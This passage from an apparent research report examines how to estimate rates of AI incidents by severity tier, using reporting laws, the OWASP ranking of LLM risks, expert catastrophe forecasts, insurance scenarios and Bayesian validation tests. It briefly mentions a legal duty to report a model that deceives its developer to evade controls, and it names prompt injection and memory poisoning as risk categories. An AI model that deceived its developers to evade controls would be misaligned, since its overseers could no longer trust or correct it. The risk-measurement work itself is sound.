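California's SB 53 requires a few developers of the most advanced models to report incidents, and a similar New York law takes effect in 2027. As of May 2026, the pragmatic classification framework found no other jurisdiction with a reporting duty specific to AI. Neither law requires authorities to publish the reports, so outside modellers may never see them.

The thresholds are a further obstacle. SB 53 sets its threshold for catastrophic harm at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage. Gomez and colleagues point out that a data breach causing documented psychological harm among 10,000 users could fall below both limits. They also found that the EU and California rules mostly require harm to have occurred, which excludes near misses. California does, however, require companies to report a model that deceives its developer to get around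 controls, even if nobody is harmed.

A high reporting threshold removes the lower tiers that pooling relies on. In the earlier power-law example (α of about 1), 400 incidents were enough to estimate the rate of harm 1,000 times the minimum to within a factor of two. If companies must report only harm at least 100 times the minimum, about four of those incidents remain. The margin of error on α then grows from 0.1 to about 1, so the estimated rate could be ten times too high or too low even one tier above the threshold. The count of four is also compatible with a true average anywhere from one to ten, which adds further uncertainty.

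Without a count of minor incidents, an escalation chain has no denominator. An analyst could take that count from a public database, but if companies reported every severe incident while the database still caught only 1% of minor ones, the ratio of severe to minor incidents would be 100 times too high.

The EU's rules on digital failures at financial firms set much lower thresholds. Their criteria for a major incident include losses above €100,000, disruption lasting more than 24 hours and effects on more than 10% of users. Firms must also combine incidents that share a root cause, so a series of small failures can together reach the threshold. If losses from AI followed a power law with an α of 1, a loss threshold of 100,000 would capture 10,000 times as many incidents as a threshold of one billion.

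## What has been done with expert forecasts and AI incidents so far?

No published model appears to pool AI incident counts across severity tiers. In the nearest work, researchers have separately corrected incident counts for errors, modelled how failures turn into harm, and asked experts how likely each level of harm is. The closest anyone has come to combining counts with expert judgement is a ranking of security risks, which leaves out severity.

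### Parts of a model

In work on incident counts, Abraham and colleagues estimate how long incident reports take to appear, so that recent months do not look safer just because reports are late. They also include Google search volumes to help separate a rise in incidents from a rise in public attention. Their model covers one type of AI system at a time and does not link the severity levels of its incidents.

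*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) models the step from failure to harm. It splits the probability of harm into two factors:

P(H) = P(F) × P(H | F, A)

P(F) is the probability that a system fails, and P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure causes harm at automation level A. The second probability is one step of an escalation chain, and automation level is a measured cause that affects it. The main difficulty is counting the failures that did no harm. If a company's agents fail 1,000 times and staff catch all but ten of the failures before they cause harm, P(H | F, A) is 0.01, but a public database would contain at most those ten. The paper therefore recommends working with companies that log near misses. Aviation has a mature confidential system for reporting near misses, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* finds no widely adopted equivalent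 for AI.

For extreme outcomes, *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) starts from the record of a similar, older technology. If a warehouse replaces its picking machines with AI-driven robots, data on the old machines supply a distribution F₀ for ordinary outcomes. Experts then choose a small probability ε of an extreme failure, which follows a separate distribution F₁:

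F(x) = (1 − ε) F₀(x) + ε F₁(x)

The analyst revises ε, which works much like an escalation probability and is just as hard to estimate from data, as incidents arrive. A thousand outcomes, none of them extreme, rule out only values above 0.3% at 95% confidence.

### A vote and a count

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, ranks the ten most important risks in applications built on large language models. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, a 2026 paper by two of the list's leaders, checks the experts' votes for the ranking against 6,639 labelled incidents. Of these, 6,297 came from databases of software vulnerabilities and 342 from a collection of AI harms and controversies. Three language models sorted the incidents into 20 risk categories or marked them as outside the list's scope.

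The sorting was unreliable in some categories. Precision is the share of incidents in a category that really belong there. It ranged from 93% for prompt injection, in which an attacker's text takes control of a model, down to 13% for attacks on the stores of numerical data that models search. Recall is the share of a category's true incidents that the classifier finds. Together they give a corrected count:

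true number = recorded number × precision / recall

If the classifier puts 100 incidents in a category with 13% precision and 50% recall, the corrected number is 100 × 0.13 / 0.50 = 26. The analysis describes its corrections for low-precision categories as upward, but low precision lowers the estimate in this formula, and only low recall raises it. The Bayesian model treats precision and recall as uncertain and carries that uncertainty into the rates, so most categories could plausibly occupy any of ten or more places in the incident ranking.

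Some of the corrections come almost entirely from priors. All 323 hand checks of precision concerned software vulnerabilities, so precision for AI harms has a flat prior with a mean of 0.5. For 16 of the 20 categories, recall for AI harms has a prior mean of about 1%. At those two means, one recorded harm is corrected to about 50 real ones. One person judged all 1,200 incidents in the answer key and overruled the language models' consensus on 553 of them.

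The corrected incident ranking agrees only weakly with the experts' ranking. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is about 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. Experts ranked prompt injection first, but it came 12th by incidents, perhaps because companies already defend against it. Misinformation came second by incidents and 13th by expert votes. Experts ranked the poisoning of an AI system's stored memory fourth, but it came 16th by incidents, probably because the threat is new. A low incident count can therefore mean that a danger is minor, that defences work, or that attackers have barely started.

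The final ranking gives a weight of 0.75 to the votes of about 29 practitioners and 0.25 to the incident data. In a posterior, the weight would follow from the amount of data, as the gamma-Poisson weight m/(m + a) does. If the experts' opinion were worth 30 incidents (a = 30), the data would get these weights:

| Expected incidents (m) | Weight in a posterior | Fixed weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
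| 10 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 300 | 0.91 | 0.25 |

OWASP's blend makes one exception, for three categories whose recall the data cannot estimate, and ranks those by votes alone.

The main fault of these data is bias, which more incidents of the same kind would not reduce. A posterior that ignored the bias would put 91% of its weight on a badly skewed count, so fixed weights are not necessarily worse. A model that included the bias would be better than either, because the weight on the data would level off as incidents accumulated, at a point that depends on how large the bias might be. The analysis gives reasons for giving the votes more weight than the data, but it does not calculate the 0.75 from the quality of either source.

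The ranking does not show how often severe harm occurs, because the analysis counts a trivial software flaw and a ruinous breach as one incident each. It does pool kinds of risk, by adding the incidents of four narrow risks to broader categories.

### What 272 experts expect by 2030

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports expert judgements on severity from a Delphi study. The study had 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each of the 24 risks.

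MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study, has published the question it put to experts. They spread 100 points over five levels of harm (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic) according to how likely each was to result from a given risk over 2025 to 2030. The catastrophic level starts at a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy and privacy. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for the five risks with the highest average severity. "Business as usual" means no additional measures against AI risks, and "pragmatic mitigations" means cost-effective ones.

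| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

Under business as usual, the estimated probability of a catastrophe within five years was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. If those 18 were independent and each had a probability of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that period would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the catastrophes are probably correlated and the experts did not estimate the combined probability.

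To turn the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities into a prior, an analyst can start by assuming a constant rate. A probability p over five years implies a rate of −ln(1 − p)/5, here 0.048 a year, or one catastrophe in 21 years. But one percentage cannot determine both parameters of a gamma prior. To match 21.5%, a shape of 1 requires b = 18.3 years and gives a mean rate of one catastrophe in 18 years, while a shape of 0.1 requires b = 0.49 years and gives a mean rate of one in five years. The published 95% interval, from 16.9% to 26.4%, does not help in choosing the shape, because it describes uncertainty about the panel's average rather than about the rate of catastrophes.

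The average also doesn't show how much the experts disagree. The invented panels below both average 21.5%, and each expert in them is sure of a constant rate.

| Panel | Catastrophe in the first five years | Catastrophe in the next five, if the first five had none |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone says 21.5% | 21.5% | 21.5% |
| A quarter say 80%, the rest say 2% | 21.5% | 7.0% |

Five years without such an incident would give the first panel no reason to change its forecast, but would nearly rule out the forecasts of the alarmed quarter of the second. Saeri and colleagues found that experts' views on severity differed most in the tails, so the second panel may be more realistic. The study's data are public, so an analyst could build the prior from individual answers instead of the mean.

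The five-level answers could also supply escalation probabilities. Suppose an expert puts 40 points on severe harm and 20 on catastrophic. The chance of reaching at least the severe tier in five years is then 60%, which implies a rate of 0.183 a year. The 20% chance of catastrophic harm implies a rate of 0.0446 a year. Dividing the catastrophic rate by the first rate gives an escalation probability of 0.24. Dividing 20 points by 60 would give 0.33, which is too high because several severe incidents could occur in five years, each with its own chance of escalating.

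All of this assumes that the experts had single events in mind, but some evidently added up harm over time. One justified a rating for discrimination by its total cost per year across recruitment, insurance and loans. A Poisson rate counts separate events, so it makes no sense for harm that accumulates steadily.

Matching the experts' levels to those in incident databases is also risky. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's scale also ends in "catastrophic", but it is very unlikely that any of the ten incidents with its top rating for direct financial harm cost $100 billion. An analyst who matched the two scales by name would therefore count all ten as catastrophes on the experts' scale, although an AI incident that severe has probably never happened.

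### A catastrophe that kills one person in ten

Forecast probabilities for much worse events are far lower. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population. In May and June 2026 the institute asked its expert panel a similar question, and the panel gave a 0.3% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

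The institute's new dashboard collects forecasts from four language models and reports the median. On 10 September 2026, the median was 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The table converts both sets of forecasts into average rates for each period. This conversion assumes that the experts' first forecast also runs to the end of 2030.

| Period | Expert panel | Language models |
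|---|---|---|
| 2026 to 2030 | one in 1,500 years | one in 900 years |
| 2031 to 2050 | one in 1,200 years | one in 350 years |
| 2051 to 2100 | one in 1,600 years | one in 720 years |

The experts' rate hardly changes, so a constant-rate model would describe their forecasts fairly well. It would not suit the language models' forecasts, which put the chance at only 0.01% for the first twelve months and imply an average rate about 14 times as high for the rest of the period to 2030.

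A few years without a catastrophe provide little evidence about whether such estimates are right. By the Rule of Three, ruling out the experts' rate with 95% confidence would take about 4,500 years without a catastrophe. If someone now thinks 3% and 0.3% are equally likely to be the right figure for 2030, and no catastrophe happens before 2031, they should still give the 3% figure a 49.3% chance of having been right.

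In July 2026, one of the four language models matched superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, on the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark. This is evidence of skill on questions whose answers are known, but nobody can yet score a forecast for 2050. The four models come from only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, so their errors are probably correlated. Even so, their forecasts for 2050 range from 1.5% to 7.5%.

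The models' forecasts were also sensitive to the pace of AI progress. Conditional on capabilities reaching the 75th percentile of each model's own forecast, the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. An analyst could use that factor as the effect of faster progress on the top severity tier, though it would be a judgement rather than a measurement.

The institute's panel and the Delphi panel seem to disagree widely. The first expects one catastrophe in 1,500 years and the second expects one in 21. Much of the gap could come from their definitions. The institute's threshold of ten per cent of the world's population is about 800 million people, 800 times the Delphi study's threshold for deaths. If the rate of harm follows a power law, an exponent α of 0.64 would account for the whole gap.

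But $100 billion in losses would also meet the Delphi threshold. The dashboard, which also tracks smaller disasters, treats $220 billion in damage as equivalent to 100,000 deaths, so $100 billion corresponds to about 45,000. If the Delphi experts were thinking of losses of that size, α would be 0.44. The implied rate of events that kill ten million people is one in 90 years if the experts were thinking of deaths and one in 220 years if they were thinking of losses. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the gap may also arise because specialists in a risk often give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than superforecasters do.

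### Is any number better than none?

In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) calls the probability of human extinction from AI "a hunch with a percent sign". Weather forecasts are based on physics and long records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash on a century of flights, but AI has never caused an extinction. In a 2022 exercise with 169 participants, answers in nearly every group ranged from 0% to about 75%. Shendruk argues that averaging them only turns many baseless numbers into one. Shendruk also quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write that forecasters have no special knowledge or models that make their hunches more credible than anyone else's.

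The objection is strongest for extinction, which no incident record can contain. It is weaker for smaller disasters, such as one that kills a hundred people, because there are lesser incidents to count and safeguards to test. Cooke and colleagues showed that averaging forecasts can help on questions with known answers, but it is unknown whether it helps when nobody has relevant experience.

The usual reply is that decisions need a number anyway. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and would halve the rate of a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. On expected cost, the safeguard is worth buying if the catastrophe would otherwise happen more than once every 500 years. A government that declines to estimate the rate still has to decide whether to buy the safeguard, and either decision is a bet on whether the rate is above that threshold. A rough estimate is enough if all plausible rates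 are on the same side of the threshold.

This reply justifies using a rough number, but it doesn't make the number reliable. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* accepts as a valid finding that the evidence cannot support even an order-of-magnitude estimate. As a middle course, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, ask assessors with little or no history to place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and to write down the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. With a band from once in 100 years to once in 1,000 years, the government would know that the estimate didn't settle the decision about the safeguard.

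### Pricing imagined disasters

Scenarios can make a risk estimate easier to criticise. Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, define risk modelling as describing each causal step from a hazard to a harm and estimating how likely and how harmful the steps are. Both tasks are needed, because estimates alone give an incomplete picture of the risk and scenarios alone cannot guide trade-offs. They found in their review that most AI work does only one of the two. Developers mainly publish tests of what their models can do, which are only inputs to a risk estimate.

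Splitting a scenario into steps still leaves experts guessing at each one. Suppose the rate of a disaster is the product of four factors, and experts know each to within a factor of three in either direction. If their errors are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of about nine, and perfect data on one factor would reduce that only to 6.7. If all four errors have the same cause, such as a general overestimate of what attackers can do, the product could be wrong by a factor of 81. Splitting the scenario is still useful because critics can dispute a particular step and some steps can be tested.

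Insurers already estimate the cost of disasters that have never happened. The US government's Terrorism Risk Insurance Program requires them to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) quotes one such exercise, in which a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta. The instructions specify the time, the amount of explosive and the wind, and insurers must estimate losses from property damage, interrupted business and workers' injuries. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, August 2026) proposes that the federal government run the same kind of exercise for the most severe AI risks.

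The terrorism exercise asks mainly how much an attack would cost, not how often to expect one, so it leaves out the quantity that incident models are meant to estimate. Carpenter and colleagues add it. In their scheme, an agency writes a detailed scenario, underwriters estimate both its probability and its losses, the agency publishes the results, and the cycle starts again. The simplest version of their mathematics is a compound Poisson process, in which total losses over time t are

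X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

The number of events N(t) follows a Poisson distribution, and each Z is the loss from one event. If the rate is one event every 1,000 years and the mean loss is $500 billion, the expected loss is $500 million a year.

Carpenter and colleagues sort possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. Analysts who rely only on the first group assume that nothing worse than the past can occur. Each new scenario moves a catastrophe from the third group to the second. Carpenter and colleagues also want scenario writers to work independently of the underwriters. This seems wise, because someone who has spent weeks making a scenario convincing is a poor judge of its probability.

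Detailed scenarios make losses easier to estimate but probabilities harder. An attack on one street corner at one hour is extremely unlikely, so the total risk has to come from adding up many such scenarios. If 1,000 separate variants each have a rate of one in a million years, together they have a rate of one in 1,000 years. Underwriters who cannot imagine anything rarer than one in 100,000 years would assign that rate to each variant and make the total ten times too high. Overlapping scenarios would also inflate the total, while scenarios that nobody has imagined would be missing from it. Perhaps for these reasons, *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, which bases its loss sizes on scenarios, presents them as a way to stress-test conclusions and not as final insurance rates.

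Scenario estimates would be most useful to a hierarchical model if the underwriters gave a probability for each step, because near misses could then update the probabilities of the early steps. Suppose they judge that one in 100 intrusions by an AI agent would get past a power company's first safeguard, and that this judgement should count as much as 100 observed intrusions. If 12 of the next 400 logged intrusions get past it, the estimate rises from 0.01 to 13/500, or 0.026. The estimated rate of the whole scenario also rises 2.6-fold, even though no disaster has happened.

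## How can such a model be tested?

If a model predicts one AI catastrophe in 63 years, nobody can test it soon by waiting for one. Analysts can instead simulate incident records, compare the model's predictions with existing counts, hide a tier and try to predict it, and vary the strength of the prior. A model can pass all four tests and still be wrong about the top tier, because a tier with no incidents provides almost no evidence about the step up from the tier below.

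### Simulated records

In a simulation, the analyst knows the right answer. They choose a true rate and a true link, generate incident counts from them, fit the model and check whether its 95% interval contains the truth.

The model should be tested on many simulated records, because the result from a single one can mislead. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, give an example in which a correct program seems to miss the true value because of an unlucky draw, while a faulty one seems to find it because its posterior is far too wide. Their method is to repeatedly draw a true value from the prior, generate data from it, fit the model, take a set of random draws from the posterior and count how many are below the true value. With 99 draws, every count from 0 to 99 should be equally likely. Counts that pile up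 at both ends show that the posteriors are too narrow, and counts that cluster in the middle show that they are too wide.

Simulation-based calibration checks only the computation. Talts and colleagues stress that passing does not guarantee that the model can capture the truth. A program that ignored the incident counts and returned the prior would pass, because the true values and the draws would come from the same distribution. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) shows that the check's sensitivity depends on which quantities are tested. For severity tiers, the analyst should check the top-tier rate and a quantity that depends on the data, such as the likelihood.

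The analyst can test the effect of a wrong link by generating data under one link and fitting a model that assumes another. Suppose each simulated record has 1,100 opportunities to escalate at the lower steps, each with probability 0.10, and ten tier-3 incidents that could reach tier 4. One model assumes the same escalation probability at every step, and the other puts a flat prior on the probability at the last step. The table shows how often each model's 95% interval contains the true probability for the last step.

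| True probability at the last step | Same probability at every step | Flat prior on the last step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 95% | 93% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 90% |
| 0.001 | 0% | 0% |

The first model works only if its link is right. The flat prior gives acceptable results when the probability is 0.01 but fails completely at 0.001, because the lower end of its interval is 0.0023 even when none of the ten incidents escalates. The simulation shows how serious each mistake would be, but it doesn't show which row describes real incidents.

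Simulation is also useful for comparing methods when real accidents are too rare to show which is most accurate. *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies* (Bier and Yi, 1995) uses it to compare several ways of estimating accident rates from near misses.

### Would the model produce the counts seen?

A prior predictive check generates tier counts from the prior alone. For example, with 400 minor incidents a year, seemingly harmless flat priors on three escalation steps predict an average of 50 catastrophes a year. They also give only a 3% chance that the proportion of minor incidents that become catastrophes is below one in 1,000. An expert who finds these predictions absurd can reject the priors without any incident data.

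A posterior predictive check generates counts from the fitted model and compares them with the observed counts. Suppose 1,000 incidents reach tier 1, 30 reach tier 2 and ten reach tier 3. A single escalation probability fitted to both steps is 0.039, which gives an expected count of about 1.5 at tier 3. The chance of seeing ten or more is less than one in 100,000, so the analyst can reject the assumption that both steps share one probability. The check has little power at a tier with no incidents, because zero is a likely count under a wide range of rates.

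The test's result also depends on which counts the analyst compares. The first version of the Ohio crash model in *Beyond Empirical Bayes* matched the overall distribution of crashes and the average for each class of road. Its errors on the busiest and longest segments appeared only when the study grouped segments by traffic and length. The revised model fixed those errors but still predicted 20% to 30% too many crashes on rural segments of medium length. An AI incident model could also match the total at every tier while predicting too many incidents for one mechanism and too few for another.

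Formal tests of fit can be weak too. Quigley and colleagues tested whether a negative binomial distribution fitted their derailment counts and could not reject it at the 1% level. But with 66 derailments spread over 59 types, many other distributions would probably have passed.

### Hiding a tier

A harder test is to hide the highest tier that has data and predict it from the tiers below. If there are 1,000 incidents at tier 1, 100 at tier 2 and ten at tier 3, the analyst fits the model to the first two tiers and predicts the count at tier 3. The analyst should score the prediction with a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they really believe. One such rule takes the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual count.

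If the first step's escalation probability also applies to the second, the probability of exactly ten tier-3 incidents is about 0.13. A flat prior on the second step makes every count from 0 to 100 equally likely, so ten has a probability of 0.0099. A count of ten therefore favors the shared probability by a factor of about 13.

Suppose a third model uses the same probability for the first two steps but assumes that a further safeguard lets only one in 100 tier-3 incidents reach tier 4. It makes the same prediction for tier 3 as the winning model, so it gets the same score, but its estimate for tier 4 is only a tenth as high. Predicting the hidden tier accurately is therefore evidence about the steps below that tier, but it is evidence about the next step only if that step works in the same way.

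A better score would not solve this. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) proves that proper scoring rules can fail to detect arbitrarily large differences between the tails of two distributions, because a tiny addition to a distribution can transform its tail while barely changing its expected score. For example, if harm follows a power law with an α of 2, but one incident in 1,000 comes instead from a power law with an α of 0.5, the far tail of the combined distribution has an α of 0.5.

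| Harm, as a multiple of the minimum | Incidents above this level, compared with the pure power law |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.03 times as many |
| 1,000 | 33 times as many |
| 1,000,000 | a million times as many |

A few hundred incidents, nearly all of them minor, would be very unlikely to reveal the addition. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that evaluating forecasts of rare events can take large samples, even when a suitable score exists.

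Road researchers come close to a hidden-tier test when they estimate crashes from near misses and compare the estimates with real crashes. Yue, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this for three intersections in Surrey, British Columbia, in *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation in peak over threshold*. Their method fits a separate distribution to the most extreme near misses and extrapolates from it to crashes. The result depends on where "extreme" begins, and earlier work in various fields had used the top 5%, 10% or 12% of observations. Yue and colleagues had the model estimate this threshold, and compared five versions of the model. The version with a lognormal distribution for ordinary near misses gave the most accurate crash estimates. However, an analyst who uses the crash record to choose a model in this way needs other intersections to test it.

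A related method extrapolates to heavier use of a model instead of to more severe incidents. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses small evaluation sets to forecast how risks grow when a model handles many more queries. Building a test set of billions of queries would be infeasible, but the paper argues that a forecast for that scale needs only slightly more extrapolation. Nobody can confirm this before release. The method also assumes that future queries will resemble past ones, though developers who keep forecasting during deployment can make corrections as evidence arrives.

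### Strengthening and weakening the prior

In *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021) propose a quick test of how much the prior matters. The analyst raises the prior to a power slightly above one to strengthen it, or slightly below one to weaken it, and sees how the posterior changes. The analyst then does the same with the likelihood.

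For a gamma prior with shape a and rate b, the new shape is αa − α + 1 and the new rate is αb. Scaling a Poisson likelihood has the same effect as observing α times as many events in α times as many years. The table applies this to the earlier expert prior, with a = 0.44 and b = 17.7 years, after ten years without a catastrophe.

| Power | Estimate when scaling the prior | Estimate when scaling the likelihood |
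|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | one in 44 years | one in 58 years |
| 1 | one in 63 years | one in 63 years |
| 1.25 | one in 107 years | one in 69 years |

Over this range, scaling the prior changes the estimate by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.2 for scaling the likelihood. According to Kallioinen and colleagues, sensitivity mainly to the prior suggests that the data are weak, whereas strong sensitivity to both would suggest that the prior and the data conflict. Their example of weak data is a researcher who expects an event in about one case in 1,000 and observes none in 100 cases, which is much like an empty severity tier.

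They also provide an automatic warning based on how far the whole posterior moves. For a standard normal distribution, the threshold they suggest corresponds to the mean shifting by about 0.3 standard deviations when the power changes by a factor of two.

The test cannot detect every kind of dependence on the prior. A flat prior stays flat when raised to any power, so the test detects no sensitivity to it. Yet replacing a flat prior on the last escalation probability with an expert's judgement could change the top-tier estimate tenfold.

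Power-scaling also leaves the form of the link unchanged. In a hierarchical model, Kallioinen and colleagues advise scaling only the top-level priors, such as those on a and b, because also scaling the shared distribution would affect the groups' rates twice. A model with one escalation probability for every step could therefore pass the check easily, even if that assumption made its top-tier estimate ten times too high. Its 1,110 opportunities to escalate would outweigh most priors.

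Analysts also should not keep adjusting a prior until the warnings stop. In an example about predicting body fat, Kallioinen and colleagues chose a prior that looked reasonable but pulled one coefficient towards zero, to −1.45, compared with −1.86 under a prior scaled to the data. They had not intended this effect, so changing the prior was sensible. But a warning alone is not a reason to change a prior that expresses an expert's considered belief.

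### Tests against later accidents

The best published evidence on pooling comes from predicting later accidents. In *State-of-the-art approaches to road accident black spot management and safety analysis*, Elvik (2007) used accidents from 1997 to 2000 on 21,738 one-kilometre sections of Norwegian road to predict accidents from 2001 to 2004. Elvik grouped the sections by their first-period count and made four pooled predictions for each group. The best of the four was closer to the later count than the raw first-period count was in 29 of 34 groups. In a similar test on nearly 3,500 sections of rural road in Portugal, with two five-year periods, pooling predicted better in all 17 groups.

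The sections with no accidents in the first period are the groups most like an empty severity tier. In both countries, about a third of second-period accidents happened on these sections.

| Sections with no accidents in the first period | Norway | Portugal |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sections | 15,178 | 2,069 |
| Predicted from their own record | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted by pooling accident counts alone | 2,011 or 3,235 | 668 or 675 |
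| Predicted by pooling with traffic and road features | 3,911 or 3,919 | 728 |
| Accidents in the second period | 4,103 | 1,275 |

The raw count is easy to beat here because it predicts zero, and any positive prediction below twice the true number is closer to the truth. In Norway, adding information about traffic and the roads brought the prediction within 5% of the true number. In Portugal, all four versions predicted only 52% to 57% as many accidents as occurred. But they predicted too many on sections that had previously had more than two accidents, and Elvik could not explain why.

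A good fit to past counts did not guarantee good predictions. The negative binomial distribution fitted the Portuguese counts well and the Norwegian counts poorly, but the Norwegian predictions showed no consistent bias across the groups.

*Validation and implication of segmentation on Empirical Bayes for highway safety studies* (Souleyrette, Haas and Maze, 2007) compared estimates from one year of crashes with five-year averages. At 873 Californian intersections, the typical error was 2.43 crashes for the raw count, 3.95 for a regression model based on traffic, and 2.03 for an estimate that pooled the two. The five-year averages included the year used for the estimates, so the test was not fully independent. At three intersections chosen for their high counts, pooling moved every estimate towards the five-year average but left it too high.

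Like the study of nuclear plant components, these studies test pooling between groups, not links between severity tiers. They also had plenty of accidents to predict, so they could reach a result within a few years.

### Why the decisive test is slow

Suppose one model estimates 0.1 catastrophes a year and another estimates 0.01. The probability of T years without a catastrophe is e^(−0.1T) under the first and e^(−0.01T) under the second, so T empty years favour the lower rate by a factor of

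e^(0.09T)

If two models predict event rates that differ by 0.09 per year, ten years without an event favor the model with the lower rate by a factor of only 2.5. Reaching a factor of ten takes ln(10)/0.09, or about 26, years without an event, and far longer for rarer events.

| Rates a year | Factor after ten empty years | Empty years needed for a factor of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.01 | 2.5 | 26 |
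| 0.01 and 0.001 | 1.09 | 256 |
| 0.001 and 0.0001 | 1.01 | 2,558 |

A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence. If one happened soon after the start, it would favour the rate of 0.1 over 0.01 by a factor of about ten. If it happened after ten years without one, the combined evidence would still favour the higher rate by a factor of about four.

If the two rates are per unit of use, the recent growth in AI use would shorten the wait to about three years. But if the length of tasks AI agents can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow about 500-fold in that time, so the evidence would come from a series of very different systems. Souleyrette and colleagues consider crash records longer than ten years impractical because traffic conditions change too much, and AI systems can change substantially within months.

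A record with no catastrophes can also be misleading if the rate is changing. Suppose the catastrophe rate starts at 0.01 a year and doubles every year. The expected number of catastrophes in the first five years is 0.31, so there is a 73% chance that none occurs. An analyst who assumed a constant rate would take five years without a catastrophe as mild support for a rate of 0.01, although the rate in year six is 0.32.

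Predictions for lower severity tiers can be tested faster. Distinguishing a rate of one severe incident a year from one every ten years takes only 2.6 years without one. Testing many groups together also helps, as it did with the Norwegian roads. If 100 AI products each have a severe incident once in 100 years, together they should have about one a year, though products that share an underlying model provide less evidence than independent ones.

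### What to report

These tests cannot settle the last step in time, so an analyst should publish the top-tier estimate under each plausible link, along with the prior and the share of the estimate that comes from data. For a gamma prior, that share is t/(t + b), the same weight as in partial pooling. For a beta prior on an escalation probability, with N opportunities to escalate, it is N/(a + b + N).

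The table does this for a record with one tier-3 incident a year for ten years and none at tier 4.

| Assumption about tier 4 | Prior mean | Posterior mean | Share from tier-4 evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat prior on the last step | one in 2 years | one in 12 years | 83% |
| Same escalation probability as the lower steps | one in 10 years | one in 10 years | 1% |
| Experts judge the last step to be 0.01, with the weight of 100 incidents | one in 100 years | one in 110 years | 9% |
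| Expert gives the tier-4 rate directly | one in 40 years | one in 63 years | 36% |

A high share does not make an estimate reliable. The share is highest under the flat prior because that prior carries little weight, but the estimate still rests on only ten incidents, none of which escalated. In the second row, the other 99% also comes from data, but from lower tiers, and is relevant only if the model links the tiers correctly. Analysts should therefore report the tier's own evidence separately from what the model borrows.

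Modelers should also publish a dated forecast for the tier below, which others can score much sooner. For this record, the forecast might be a 98% chance of no more than three tier-3 incidents next year.
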